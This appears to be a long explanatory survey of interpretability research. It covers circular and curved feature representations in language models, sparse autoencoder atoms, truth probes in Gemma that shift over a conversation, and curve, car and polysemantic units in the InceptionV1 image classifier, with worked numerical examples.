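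Some directions may also have a clear function but no label in terms of the input. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which doesn't correspond to anything in the text the program reads or writes. If a network has a direction that acts as a similar counter, collecting the passages in which it is active would not reveal its purpose. Smith saw a related problem in small language models, where some atoms helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. He concludes that a direction's meaning depends on how the rest of the network uses it, and that this can vary between contexts.

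Smith's most general argument is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. He takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program could look up a stored rule for how knights move, or its parts could together produce only legal knight moves without any part stating the rule. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, sometimes prefers a move because it has searched through many possible continuations. The preference shows up in its choice, but there may be no place inside the program that contains the reasons.

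An atom labelled "Arabic" also indicates only where the model stores the result, not how it recognized Arabic. The atom might depend only on the letters or on grammar as well, and these would be very different mechanisms.

These arguments show that a complete list of labelled directions may not exist. They don't show how much of any particular language model such a list would miss, and Smith thinks searching for directions is useful for finding examples of something. He is concerned about plans to guarantee that a model is safe by checking every entry on a list. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that the strong view has since become much less common among researchers. He thinks sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring a model, but not for finding its true variables. He cites a study of features that do not fit on a single direction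 as direct evidence against the strong hypothesis.

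## Weekdays and truth: curved concepts and directions whose meaning changes

The days of the week are the standard example of a feature that does not fit along a single direction. They form a cycle, because Monday follows Sunday, and several language models represent them as points on a circle.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). We can look for a direction that means "later in the week" with the subtraction method from word vectors. Tuesday minus Monday is (−0.38, 0.78), or (−0.43, 0.90) when scaled to length 1.

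| Day | Point | Component along the Monday-to-Tuesday direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | −0.43 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.43 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.97 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.78 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 0.00 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.78 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.97 |

The component rises until Wednesday and then falls to its lowest value on Sunday. No other direction puts the days in order from Monday to Sunday either. Monday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle, but the lowest and highest points along any direction are on opposite sides.

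Steering fails too. Adding the unscaled step (−0.38, 0.78) to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is outside the circle and closest to Thursday. The vector that moves Monday a day later moves Friday a day earlier. A rotation by 51 degrees moves every day to the next one, but it needs both coordinates:

$$(x,\ y) \mapsto (0.62x - 0.78y,\ \ 0.78x + 0.62y)$$

A single day can still have a direction. Along the direction that points at Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Wednesday.

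### How the circles were found

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features of this kind automatically. They first needed a definition, because any two unrelated features together also fill a plane. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts in one of two ways:

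- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent coordinates or separates its points into simpler groups. Points on a circle don't have independent coordinates under any rotation, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values. The seven days don't separate into simpler groups of more than two either, because no straight line passes through more than two of them. Real embeddings never fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how well one coordinate can be predicted from the other, at the rotation where they are closest to independent, and how many points fit into one narrow band.

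The researchers looked for candidates in sparse autoencoders. Two perpendicular atoms can rebuild a circle, but both must usually be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An autoencoder is more likely to learn many atoms spread around the plane, where neighbouring atoms have high cosine similarity. The researchers therefore grouped atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt embeddings from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

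In GPT-2, they found that the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each form a circle, in order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months. They viewed these shapes with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The circles usually appeared in the second and third of these directions, while the first corresponded to intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

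### Calendar arithmetic

To check whether models use the circles or only form them as a by-product, Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give.

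They then changed the day inside Mistral and Llama:

1. They fitted a linear map from the five main components of the embedding at the day's token to that day's position on a circle.
2. They replaced this position with that of another day and set the rest of the embedding to its average over all the questions.
3. They compared the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that would fit the new day.

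In early layers, swapping the circle and averaging out the rest of the embedding changed the scores almost as much as replacing the whole embedding. It was usually more effective than swapping all five components and leaving the rest alone. The circle is therefore enough for the model to identify the day mentioned in the question. The embedding may also hold the day elsewhere, and the researchers averaged out the rest because they suspected such backup copies.

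The plane that the autoencoder found in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as one fitted to the weekday questions. It also worked two layers earlier, where the plane fitted for layer 8 had almost no effect. So the unsupervised method found a more stable plane than the supervised probe did.

The weekday embeddings form seven separate clusters with nothing between them, so the feature is discrete in that sense. But positions between the clusters also have meaning. When the researchers put "very late on" before "Monday", the embedding moved toward Tuesday, and "very early on" moved it toward Sunday.

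### Counting characters along a curve

Curves can also be open. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, decides where to end a line in text with a fixed line width. A manifold is a curve, a curved surface or the equivalent in more dimensions. To predict the line break, the model has to know how many characters the line already contains, but it receives only tokens.

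A linear probe in an early layer accounted for 98.5% of the variation in this count, so there is a direction for "further along the line", though there is none for "later in the week". But when the researchers averaged the embeddings for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions held 95% of their variation. The curve is like a spiral staircase, where height is enough to identify a step even though the steps also turn.

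Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. First, the model would need some very long vectors to keep 150 counts distinguishable along a single direction, whereas a curve can separate them with vectors of similar length. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention compares vectors through dot products. If the count and width were single numbers, their product would keep rising past the point where the line should end. With a width of 50, it would be 45 × 50 = 2,250 at 45 characters and 60 × 50 = 3,000 at 60. On a circle, the dot product is largest where the two positions match. The researchers found attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer, that rotate one curve against the other so that the match comes just before the line is full.

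They confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where a line break came next. In a line of 42 characters, they also subtracted the average embedding for 42 and added the average for another count. Making this change within those six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

The researchers' dictionary represents the same curve with ten atoms. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. For most counts two atoms are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The curve rebuilt from the ten atoms closely follows the real one, with slight kinks.

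Gurnee and colleagues consider the atoms and the curve two valid descriptions of the same thing. They made progress with the atoms first. Their earlier probes had achieved little because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. But describing a single count with atoms splits it into many pieces with many connections, which they call a complexity tax.

### Spanning and tiling

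Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In spanning, which they call capture, a few atoms cover the whole space containing the curve, and the same atoms are active everywhere along it. In tiling, each atom is active on one stretch of the curve.

The weekday circle can be spanned or tiled. The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) can span it, with a decoder bias of (−1, −1) so that no strength has to be negative. Seven atoms, one pointing at each day, can tile it without a bias.

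| | Spanning | Tiling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of atoms | 2 | 7 |
| Code for Monday | 2 and 1 | 1 on the Monday atom |
| Code for Thursday | 0.10 and 1.43 | 1 on the Thursday atom |
| Average sparsity penalty | 2 λ | 1 λ |

Spanning and tiling both rebuild the seven days exactly, but tiling has half the penalty, so training favours it for the same reason that it favours a "red circle" atom. Tiles are also easier to name than spanning atoms. No ordinary word describes the first spanning atom, which is strongest on Monday, weaker on Sunday and Tuesday, and weakest on Thursday and Friday. Tile names such as "Monday" and "Thursday" are accurate, but the list of seven directions comes from how the autoencoder divides the circle.

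Bhalla and colleagues tested five autoencoder designs on Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that varied mainly in one quantity, such as age, temperature, colour or day, and found that the embeddings formed curves and curved surfaces. They then counted how many atoms it took to rebuild each shape. The reconstruction kept improving as they added atoms well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so the dictionaries did not span it compactly. Many atoms also overlapped or repeated one another instead of tiling the shape neatly. The researchers call this mixture "dilution".

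Some atoms for years tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. On the weekday circle, different atoms were strongest around different days. The researchers suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained from different random starts. A smooth range of temperatures has no natural boundaries, so two dictionaries can divide it differently and both represent it accurately.

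### Steering along the curve

Suppose someone wants to turn Monday into Thursday on the seven-day circle. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), only about a fifth as far from the centre as the days themselves. Moving along the arc instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday and stays at the full distance. Adding the Thursday atom to Monday at a strength of 2 gives (−0.80, 0.87), a point outside the circle between Wednesday and Thursday. According to Bhalla and colleagues, steering with a single atom is often unreliable because it pushes the embedding off the curve in this way.

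Steering gradually from the average embedding for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's answers smoothly. Similar steering worked when the model had to name a colour from its computer code or describe a temperature in words.

But leaving the curve is sometimes harmless. Engels and colleagues placed the weekday embedding at many angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. Their results imply that the angle determines which day Mistral uses, so a point outside the circle can still work if its angle is right. A more basic problem for ordinary steering is that the correct vector depends on the starting point. Subtracting Monday's position from Thursday's gives a vector that moves Monday exactly to Thursday, but the same vector does not move Tuesday to Friday.

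### How common the curves are

Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of atoms in GPT-2 and recognized only a few irreducible shapes. They list possible reasons: they may not have understood some high-scoring groups, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the grouping may have missed some features, or few may exist.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping atoms by cosine similarity can separate ones that belong together, because atoms that cover different parts of the same curve need not point in similar directions. They instead grouped atoms by whether the atoms tended to be active together or to exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each was active. This recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and it found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call the method unreliable,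 because many atoms respond to more than one thing. Nobody has shown what share of a model's features are curved, and most of the known examples are quantities whose order people knew in advance.

For many purposes the individual atoms are enough. Someone who wants to know whether a text mentions Wednesday can use a Wednesday atom and ignore the circle. Labels are less dependable when the surrounding words don't show what an atom does. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeats the line-length study on open models, reports that automatic labels often failed to describe the atoms' role in counting. If an atom is active about 45 characters into a line, its purpose isn't clear from its strongest examples, as with the counter Smith imagined.

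### Factual answers over a conversation

A direction's label can also become inaccurate partway through a conversation. This matters most for truth, because a direction that reliably separated true from false statements could serve as a lie detector.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such a direction in Gemma 3, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", so that they could compare both answers, including the one the model would not have chosen. They then trained a linear probe on the embedding of the answer token to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

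They summarized the results as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −1, the question contributes 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it contributes −2, because the probe now scores the non-factual answer higher.

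Their first test was a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives two false answers. The margins on new science questions and for a similar ethics direction both became negative. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned which answer is appropriate to give, which is normally the factual one. So for the main experiments they trained a new probe that also had to classify answers correctly on opposite day.

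In those, the model received one of two existing conversations as if it had taken part in it. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in the same way, as this table of its accuracy shows.

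| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers treated denials of consciousness as factual, which some people would dispute. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

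Several variations help to explain the change:

- When Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar, so the borrowed script was not the cause.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker.
- After science fiction stories that the user had asked for, the margin changed much less, even when the story was about a language model becoming conscious.
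- When the chakras conversation ended with the model criticizing its earlier replies, the margin moved partway back but did not become positive.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker form of the effect, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day. It answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the longer tests.

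A successful steering test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same result in another. The researchers fitted another direction just before the model's answer. Adding it normally made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it kept its usual effect.

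### Familiar words on an artificial grid

A prompt can also rearrange the embeddings of ordinary words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*; not the Park who defined counterfactual pairs) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list by stepping repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours, and gave only the list to Llama 3.1 8B. As the list grew, the words' average embeddings in a late layer formed a grid that matched the hidden one. In a version with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

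Park and colleagues measured the fit with Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the embeddings of each pair of words that are neighbours on the grid. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" form a chain, and their embeddings lie at 0, 4 and 1 on one axis. The energy is 4² + 3² = 25. If the embeddings move to 0, 2 and 4, it falls to 2² + 2² = 8. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. The researchers took this as a sign that the model infers the structure and then uses it.

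They also arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring. The usual weekday circle stayed in the two main components of the embeddings, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model followed the new order well.

Researchers disagree about whether the model uses the new arrangement. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the correct answers. Induction circuits are attention heads that copy earlier patterns. If "car" followed "apple" earlier, they predict "car" the next time "apple" appears. Every step in the list joins two neighbours, so copying always gives a valid answer without a map of the grid. Disabling these heads made the model substantially worse at the task.

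Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms operate. When they mixed lists from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, both shapes appeared in the embeddings, in perpendicular sets of directions. When the model had read a list from the ring, adding five times the average difference between grid and ring embeddings moved its predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Their measure of fit is less convincing. They say that lower energy means a better match to the structure, but the energy they report for the ring rose slightly with context, from 0.785 to 0.828.

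Even if the model uses the arrangement to predict the next word, it seems to have trouble using it for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same rearrangement in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, another open model. The models continued the list well when it was part of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and a few tokens separated it from their answer, although the embeddings matched the grid equally well.

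In a harder task, the models saw the list and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. They reached about 40% accuracy on the small grid and usually less elsewhere. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models largely fail to use these arrangements outside the setting that produced them.

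### A new meaning or a new judgement

When an item's component along a direction changes, either the direction has changed its meaning or the model has moved the item along a direction whose meaning is unchanged. In the weekday experiment, the evidence favours movement, because the old circle survived and the new order appeared along other directions. The grid experiment can't show that any direction changed its meaning, because Park and colleagues computed new principal components for each prompt. The axis that shows grid position after a long list may not have shown anything else before.

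For factuality, the most useful evidence comes from the science questions. Scores reversed only for answers about the topic of the conversation, which suggests that the direction kept its meaning and the model's assessment of those answers changed. If the direction had come to mean the opposite, the answer that sound can travel through a vacuum should also have started to score as factual, but it did not.

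"Assessment" may still be too strong a word. Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, "true according to the current speaker" might be a better label for the direction. That label would fit the argument between two copies, where the margin followed the speaker, and the stories, where the model was only a narrator. It would also mean that the direction was stable all along, and that "factual" was the wrong name but happened to fit when there was no conversation.

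The steering result suggests otherwise, since the same vector had opposite effects before and after the chakras conversation. But the steering used a different direction at a different position in the text, and the effect reversed in only one of the two conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also note that they could not directly test what the original direction does, because they measured it after the answer was in place.

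Training a new probe inside the chakras conversation would help separate these explanations. If some other direction still distinguished true answers about chakras from false ones, the model would have kept the information and the old probe would be tracking only what the speaker claims, so a lie detector would need to use the new direction. If no direction distinguished them, a linear probe would have nothing to detect.

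## Edges, curves and wheels in an image classifier

The idea that early layers detect edges and later layers detect wheels and cars comes from image classifiers. Much of the detailed evidence for it comes from InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, a 2014 convolutional network from Google that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. InceptionV1 has no patch tokens, but each layer produces a grid of positions covering the image, and the vector at each position is the nearest equivalent of a patch embedding. Each entry in the vector is the output of one unit. The same weights compute that entry at every position, so a unit that responds to wheels does so wherever they appear in the image. Because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, features may line up with individual units.

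### Edge filters

A first-layer unit multiplies a small square of pixels by a grid of weights, called its filter, and adds the results. If a filter has three rows that each contain the weights −1, 0 and 1, the sum is 0 over an evenly lit wall and 3 over a vertical boundary with brightness 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

Trained networks learn smoother versions of such filters, called Gabor filters, which have a few light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat it as widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in the first layer.

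Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave an influential explanation for edge-like filters in 1996. They trained a dictionary to rebuild small pieces of natural photographs from a few atoms at a time, much as a sparse autoencoder does with embeddings, and many of the atoms looked like edges. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and the exceptions often lie along a line where one surface ends and another begins, so a single edge-shaped atom can account for the whole line. Because this explanation rests on the statistics of photographs, it may also help explain why classifiers trained without a sparsity penalty learn similar filters.

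The angle of an edge is continuous. If we turn the example filter by 90 degrees, it responds to changes in brightness from top to bottom instead of from left to right. When brightness changes smoothly in a direction 30 degrees from the horizontal, the original filter gives 0.87 of its full response and the turned one gives 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, and together they identify the angle. A network therefore doesn't need a separate filter for this angle, although networks learn Gabor filters at many angles.

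### Testing ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied curves, which are only slightly more complex than edges, because researchers disagreed about whether units beyond the first layer had any meaning. They examined ten units in an early layer called mixed3b. Each unit responds most strongly to arcs at a particular angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels.

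The researchers first optimized images to make each unit respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. But a unit that responds most strongly to curves might also respond more weakly to something else, so they also examined ordinary photographs.

For one of the ten units, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops into curves, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle, and crops with no curve, without seeing the unit's responses. The strong responses were nearly always to curves. Clocks were common among the strongest examples, so the researchers checked whether the unit was detecting clocks rather than curves. They traced each response back to the units in the previous layer that had caused it, and found that these units were responding to the curved outlines.

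The weak responses are harder to explain. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Most curves in the data produce a weak response or none, partly because strong responses are so rare. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each case by the strength of the response, so that one response of 100 counted as much as a hundred responses of 1. Curves and imperfect curves then made up 55% of the weighted total. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed. Some crops he had marked as having no curve did contain one.

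Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of their curves, so the researchers also drew curves with known values. The best of these produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. However, some barely visible changes in angle or radius shifted the response by several standard deviations, so the units are less reliable than their averages suggest.

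The researchers also drew shapes that changed gradually from a sharp corner to a smooth arc. The units responded more strongly as the corner became rounder. They responded partially to straight edges at the matching orientation, which can be thought of as curves with an infinite radius. The units' responses therefore don't sharply separate edges from curves.

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair independently tested units in an image classifier with methods from brain research and found many that respond to the curvature of an object's boundary (*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*). Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in four kinds of network, including AlexNet and a ResNet, and in networks trained to recognize places rather than objects. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the networks systematically.

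### Tuning by angle

A tuning curve shows how a unit's response changes as one property of the image varies. Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated one curve unit, rotated them gradually, and recorded all the units in the family. Each unit's response formed a smooth bump around its preferred angle, and as one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose.

Ten evenly spaced units would be 36 degrees apart. In a made-up version, each unit responds with strength

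$$r = e^{-d^2/(2 \cdot 20^2)}$$

where $d$ is the difference in degrees between the curve's angle and the unit's preferred angle. Three neighbouring units would then respond as follows.

| Angle of the curve | Unit at 0° | Unit at 36° | Unit at 72° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 12° | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 18° | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 24° | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 36° | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

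No single unit represents a curve at 12 degrees, but the responses of the first two units are enough to work out its angle. There are only ten units, and each is off most of the time, but the angles they represent don't fall into ten groups. The 36 degrees in "curve at 36 degrees" is the angle at which one unit responds most, much as the atom for about 45 characters covers one stretch of the line-length curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bhalla and colleagues make a similar comparison between tuning curves in the brain and the atoms that tile curves in language models.

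The real units are unevenly spaced, and their tuning curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues say that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two different angles, partly fill these gaps.

The label also changes from layer to layer. InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers. In the first two, many also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. This weaker response disappears in the third layer, mixed3b. In the fourth, mixed4a, one unit appears to detect upward-facing curves but also responds confusingly at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which suggests a better label. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between "curve" and "cup" in this layer is a judgement call.

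### Reading and rewriting the weights

Researchers can also check a label against the weights, without choosing any images. A curve unit in mixed3b receives input from smaller curve detectors in the previous layer, each through a five-by-five grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that when a small detector's angle matches the unit's, the positive weights form an arc. The unit thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. When the small detector faces the opposite way, the weights along the same arc are negative.

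The pattern rotates with each unit's preferred angle, so one description covers all ten units. Units in later layers use these curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, as we would expect if they do detect curves.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this understanding by setting the weights of a small replacement network by hand. Edge filters fed into line detectors, line detectors fed into small-curve detectors, and the line and small-curve detectors together fed into the final ten units. On drawn curves of many angles and radii, the artificial units responded much like the real ones. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, notes in his Alignment Newsletter that the replacement has around 50,000 parameters and handles varied colours and textures less well than the original.

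The hand-written version shows that the proposed mechanism can produce the angle tuning. It doesn't reproduce everything the original units do on photographs, so the shape computation is explained more fully than the units' overall behavior.

### Wheels, windows and a car

A unit in a later layer, mixed4c, responds to cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Olah and colleagues found that the weights also encode where these parts should be. Windows increase the response when they are in the upper part of the area the unit covers, and wheels when they are in the lower part.

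A simplified unit with made-up weights shows how this works. The unit adds 1 for a window at the top and 1 for a wheel at the bottom, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero:

| Image | Window at top | Wheel at bottom | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car upside down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights have to depend on position, because otherwise an upside-down car would score the same as an upright one. The simplified unit would also respond to a bus, so we can't tell from its weights alone whether "car" or "vehicle" is the better label. Photographs and optimized images can help us decide which label fits the real unit.

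The weights from the car unit spread its signal over several units in the next layer that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs, rather than passing it to another unit reserved for cars. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition, with later layers still able to tell cars and dogs apart because the two rarely appear in the same place. The name "car" therefore fits a single unit in one layer but at best a combination of units in the next.

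A unit in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimized images for this unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, not a shared feature such as eyes that resemble headlights, so Olah and colleagues conclude that the unit is polysemantic. Its response alone doesn't reveal whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

Such units also make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

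### Random directions and the top few images

The curve and car units could be unusually clear examples, picked from a network in which any direction would look about as meaningful. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that units have no special status. For a unit $i$, they searched a set of images for the ones with the highest component along that unit's axis $e_i$. They then did the same for a random direction $v$:

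$$x' = \arg\max_x\, \phi(x) \cdot e_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = \arg\max_x\, \phi(x) \cdot v$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector that a layer produces for image $x$. The researchers tested a small network on handwritten digits and AlexNet, a well-known 2012 classifier, on photographs. The top images for a random direction shared visible properties, as those for a single unit did. One random direction in the digit network, for example, seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in its separate axes. They judged the images by eye and gave no score.

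### Matching units to labelled regions

Network Dissection, a method from MIT, replaces that judgement with a count. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several collections of labelled images into one with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most images have labels for individual pixels, so the labels show where a wheel is as well as whether there is one. The method has four steps:

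1. For each unit, find the threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data.
2. In each image, mark the region where the response is above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept.
4. Give the unit the label of the concept that fits best, if the fit is good enough.

The fit is the intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either:

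$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{marked} \cap \text{labelled}|}{|\text{marked} \cup \text{labelled}|}$$

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, 1,500 pixels are labelled "wheel", and 500 are both. The score is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25, about what the best bus and aeroplane detectors scored in two later networks. Bau and colleagues counted any unit scoring above 0.04 as a detector. With 1,600 wheel pixels and an overlap of only 100, the score would be 100 / 2,500 = 0.04, so a unit can nearly qualify as a wheel detector even when nine-tenths of the pixels it marks are something else. They report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of networks.

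They also asked people whether the automatic labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The list of automatic labels includes colours and textures but not edges or curves, so it is poorly suited to early layers.

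Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, break these results down by type of concept. Of 57 interpretable units in the first layer, 36 responded to colours and 19 to textures. Of 194 in the last convolutional layer, 114 responded to objects and 16 to parts. These counts fit the familiar account that features become more complex in later layers, but they can't confirm that the progression starts with edges, because edges weren't on the list of concepts.

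### What happened when the axes turned

To test whether units match concepts better than other directions do, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old units. They then ran the same matching procedure on the new axes. The number of different concepts matched by at least one axis fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it by less.

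The rotation loses no information. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the upper layers of a similar network, which raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones. So the network can do its task about equally well when its units don't match nameable concepts.

| | Szegedy and colleagues | Bau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Units with random directions | Units with randomly rotated axes |
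| Images considered | Those with the strongest responses | All regions above the 0.5% threshold |
| Possible labels | Any similarity a person noticed | 1,197 listed concepts |
| Result | Little difference by eye | 80% fewer concepts after rotation |

The results differ largely because the groups considered different numbers of images. Suppose wheels lie along (1, 0), dogs lie along (0, 1), and a random direction is (0.8, 0.6). Three photographs contain wheels at strengths 10, 9 and 8, and three others contain dogs at the same strengths. Along the random direction, the wheel photographs score 8, 7.2 and 6.4, and the dog photographs score 6, 5.4 and 4.8. Someone who looked only at the top three would label the direction "wheel", but half of the top six are dogs.

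Zhou and colleagues describe a real case like this. After the rotation, the best match for "head" was a mixture of units. The mixture's top images looked highly consistent, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. This is the same problem as the interpretability illusion in BERT.

Unlike the other measure, Network Dissection counts only how many different concepts from its list the axes match. It therefore misses unlisted similarities, such as the direction of a pen stroke, and ten axes that all match "sky" add only one to the total. The 80% drop shows that units cover many more listed concepts than random axes do, but it doesn't mean that 80% of random axes are meaningless.

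How well units match concepts also depends on training. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's responses during training, left accuracy about the same but substantially reduced the number of matched concepts. Training the network from three other random starts gave similar counts, but this doesn't show that the same directions formed each time.

Further training can change a unit's label. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and trained it further on places. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their labels, but one that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. The old and new concepts often shared a colour, shape or texture, so some units may have kept detecting the same simpler visual property even though their best label changed.

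### Better directions than the units

The rotation test compares units only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether other directions would be easier to name than the units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such directions in an early 256-unit layer of a ResNet. They grouped images whose response vectors pointed in similar directions and used the centre of each group as a new direction. They then scored each direction automatically by the visual similarity of the five images that activated it most strongly.

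The new directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. But the test measured whether a direction's top images look alike, which favors directions that start from a group of similar response vectors.

A second test partly addresses this. The program was given images that strongly activated a direction and chose which of two other images would also activate it. It did better on the new directions than on the units, even when the images it chose between were less extreme examples. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by object category. The program only roughly imitates human judgement, so this is moderate evidence that units are not the best directions in that layer.

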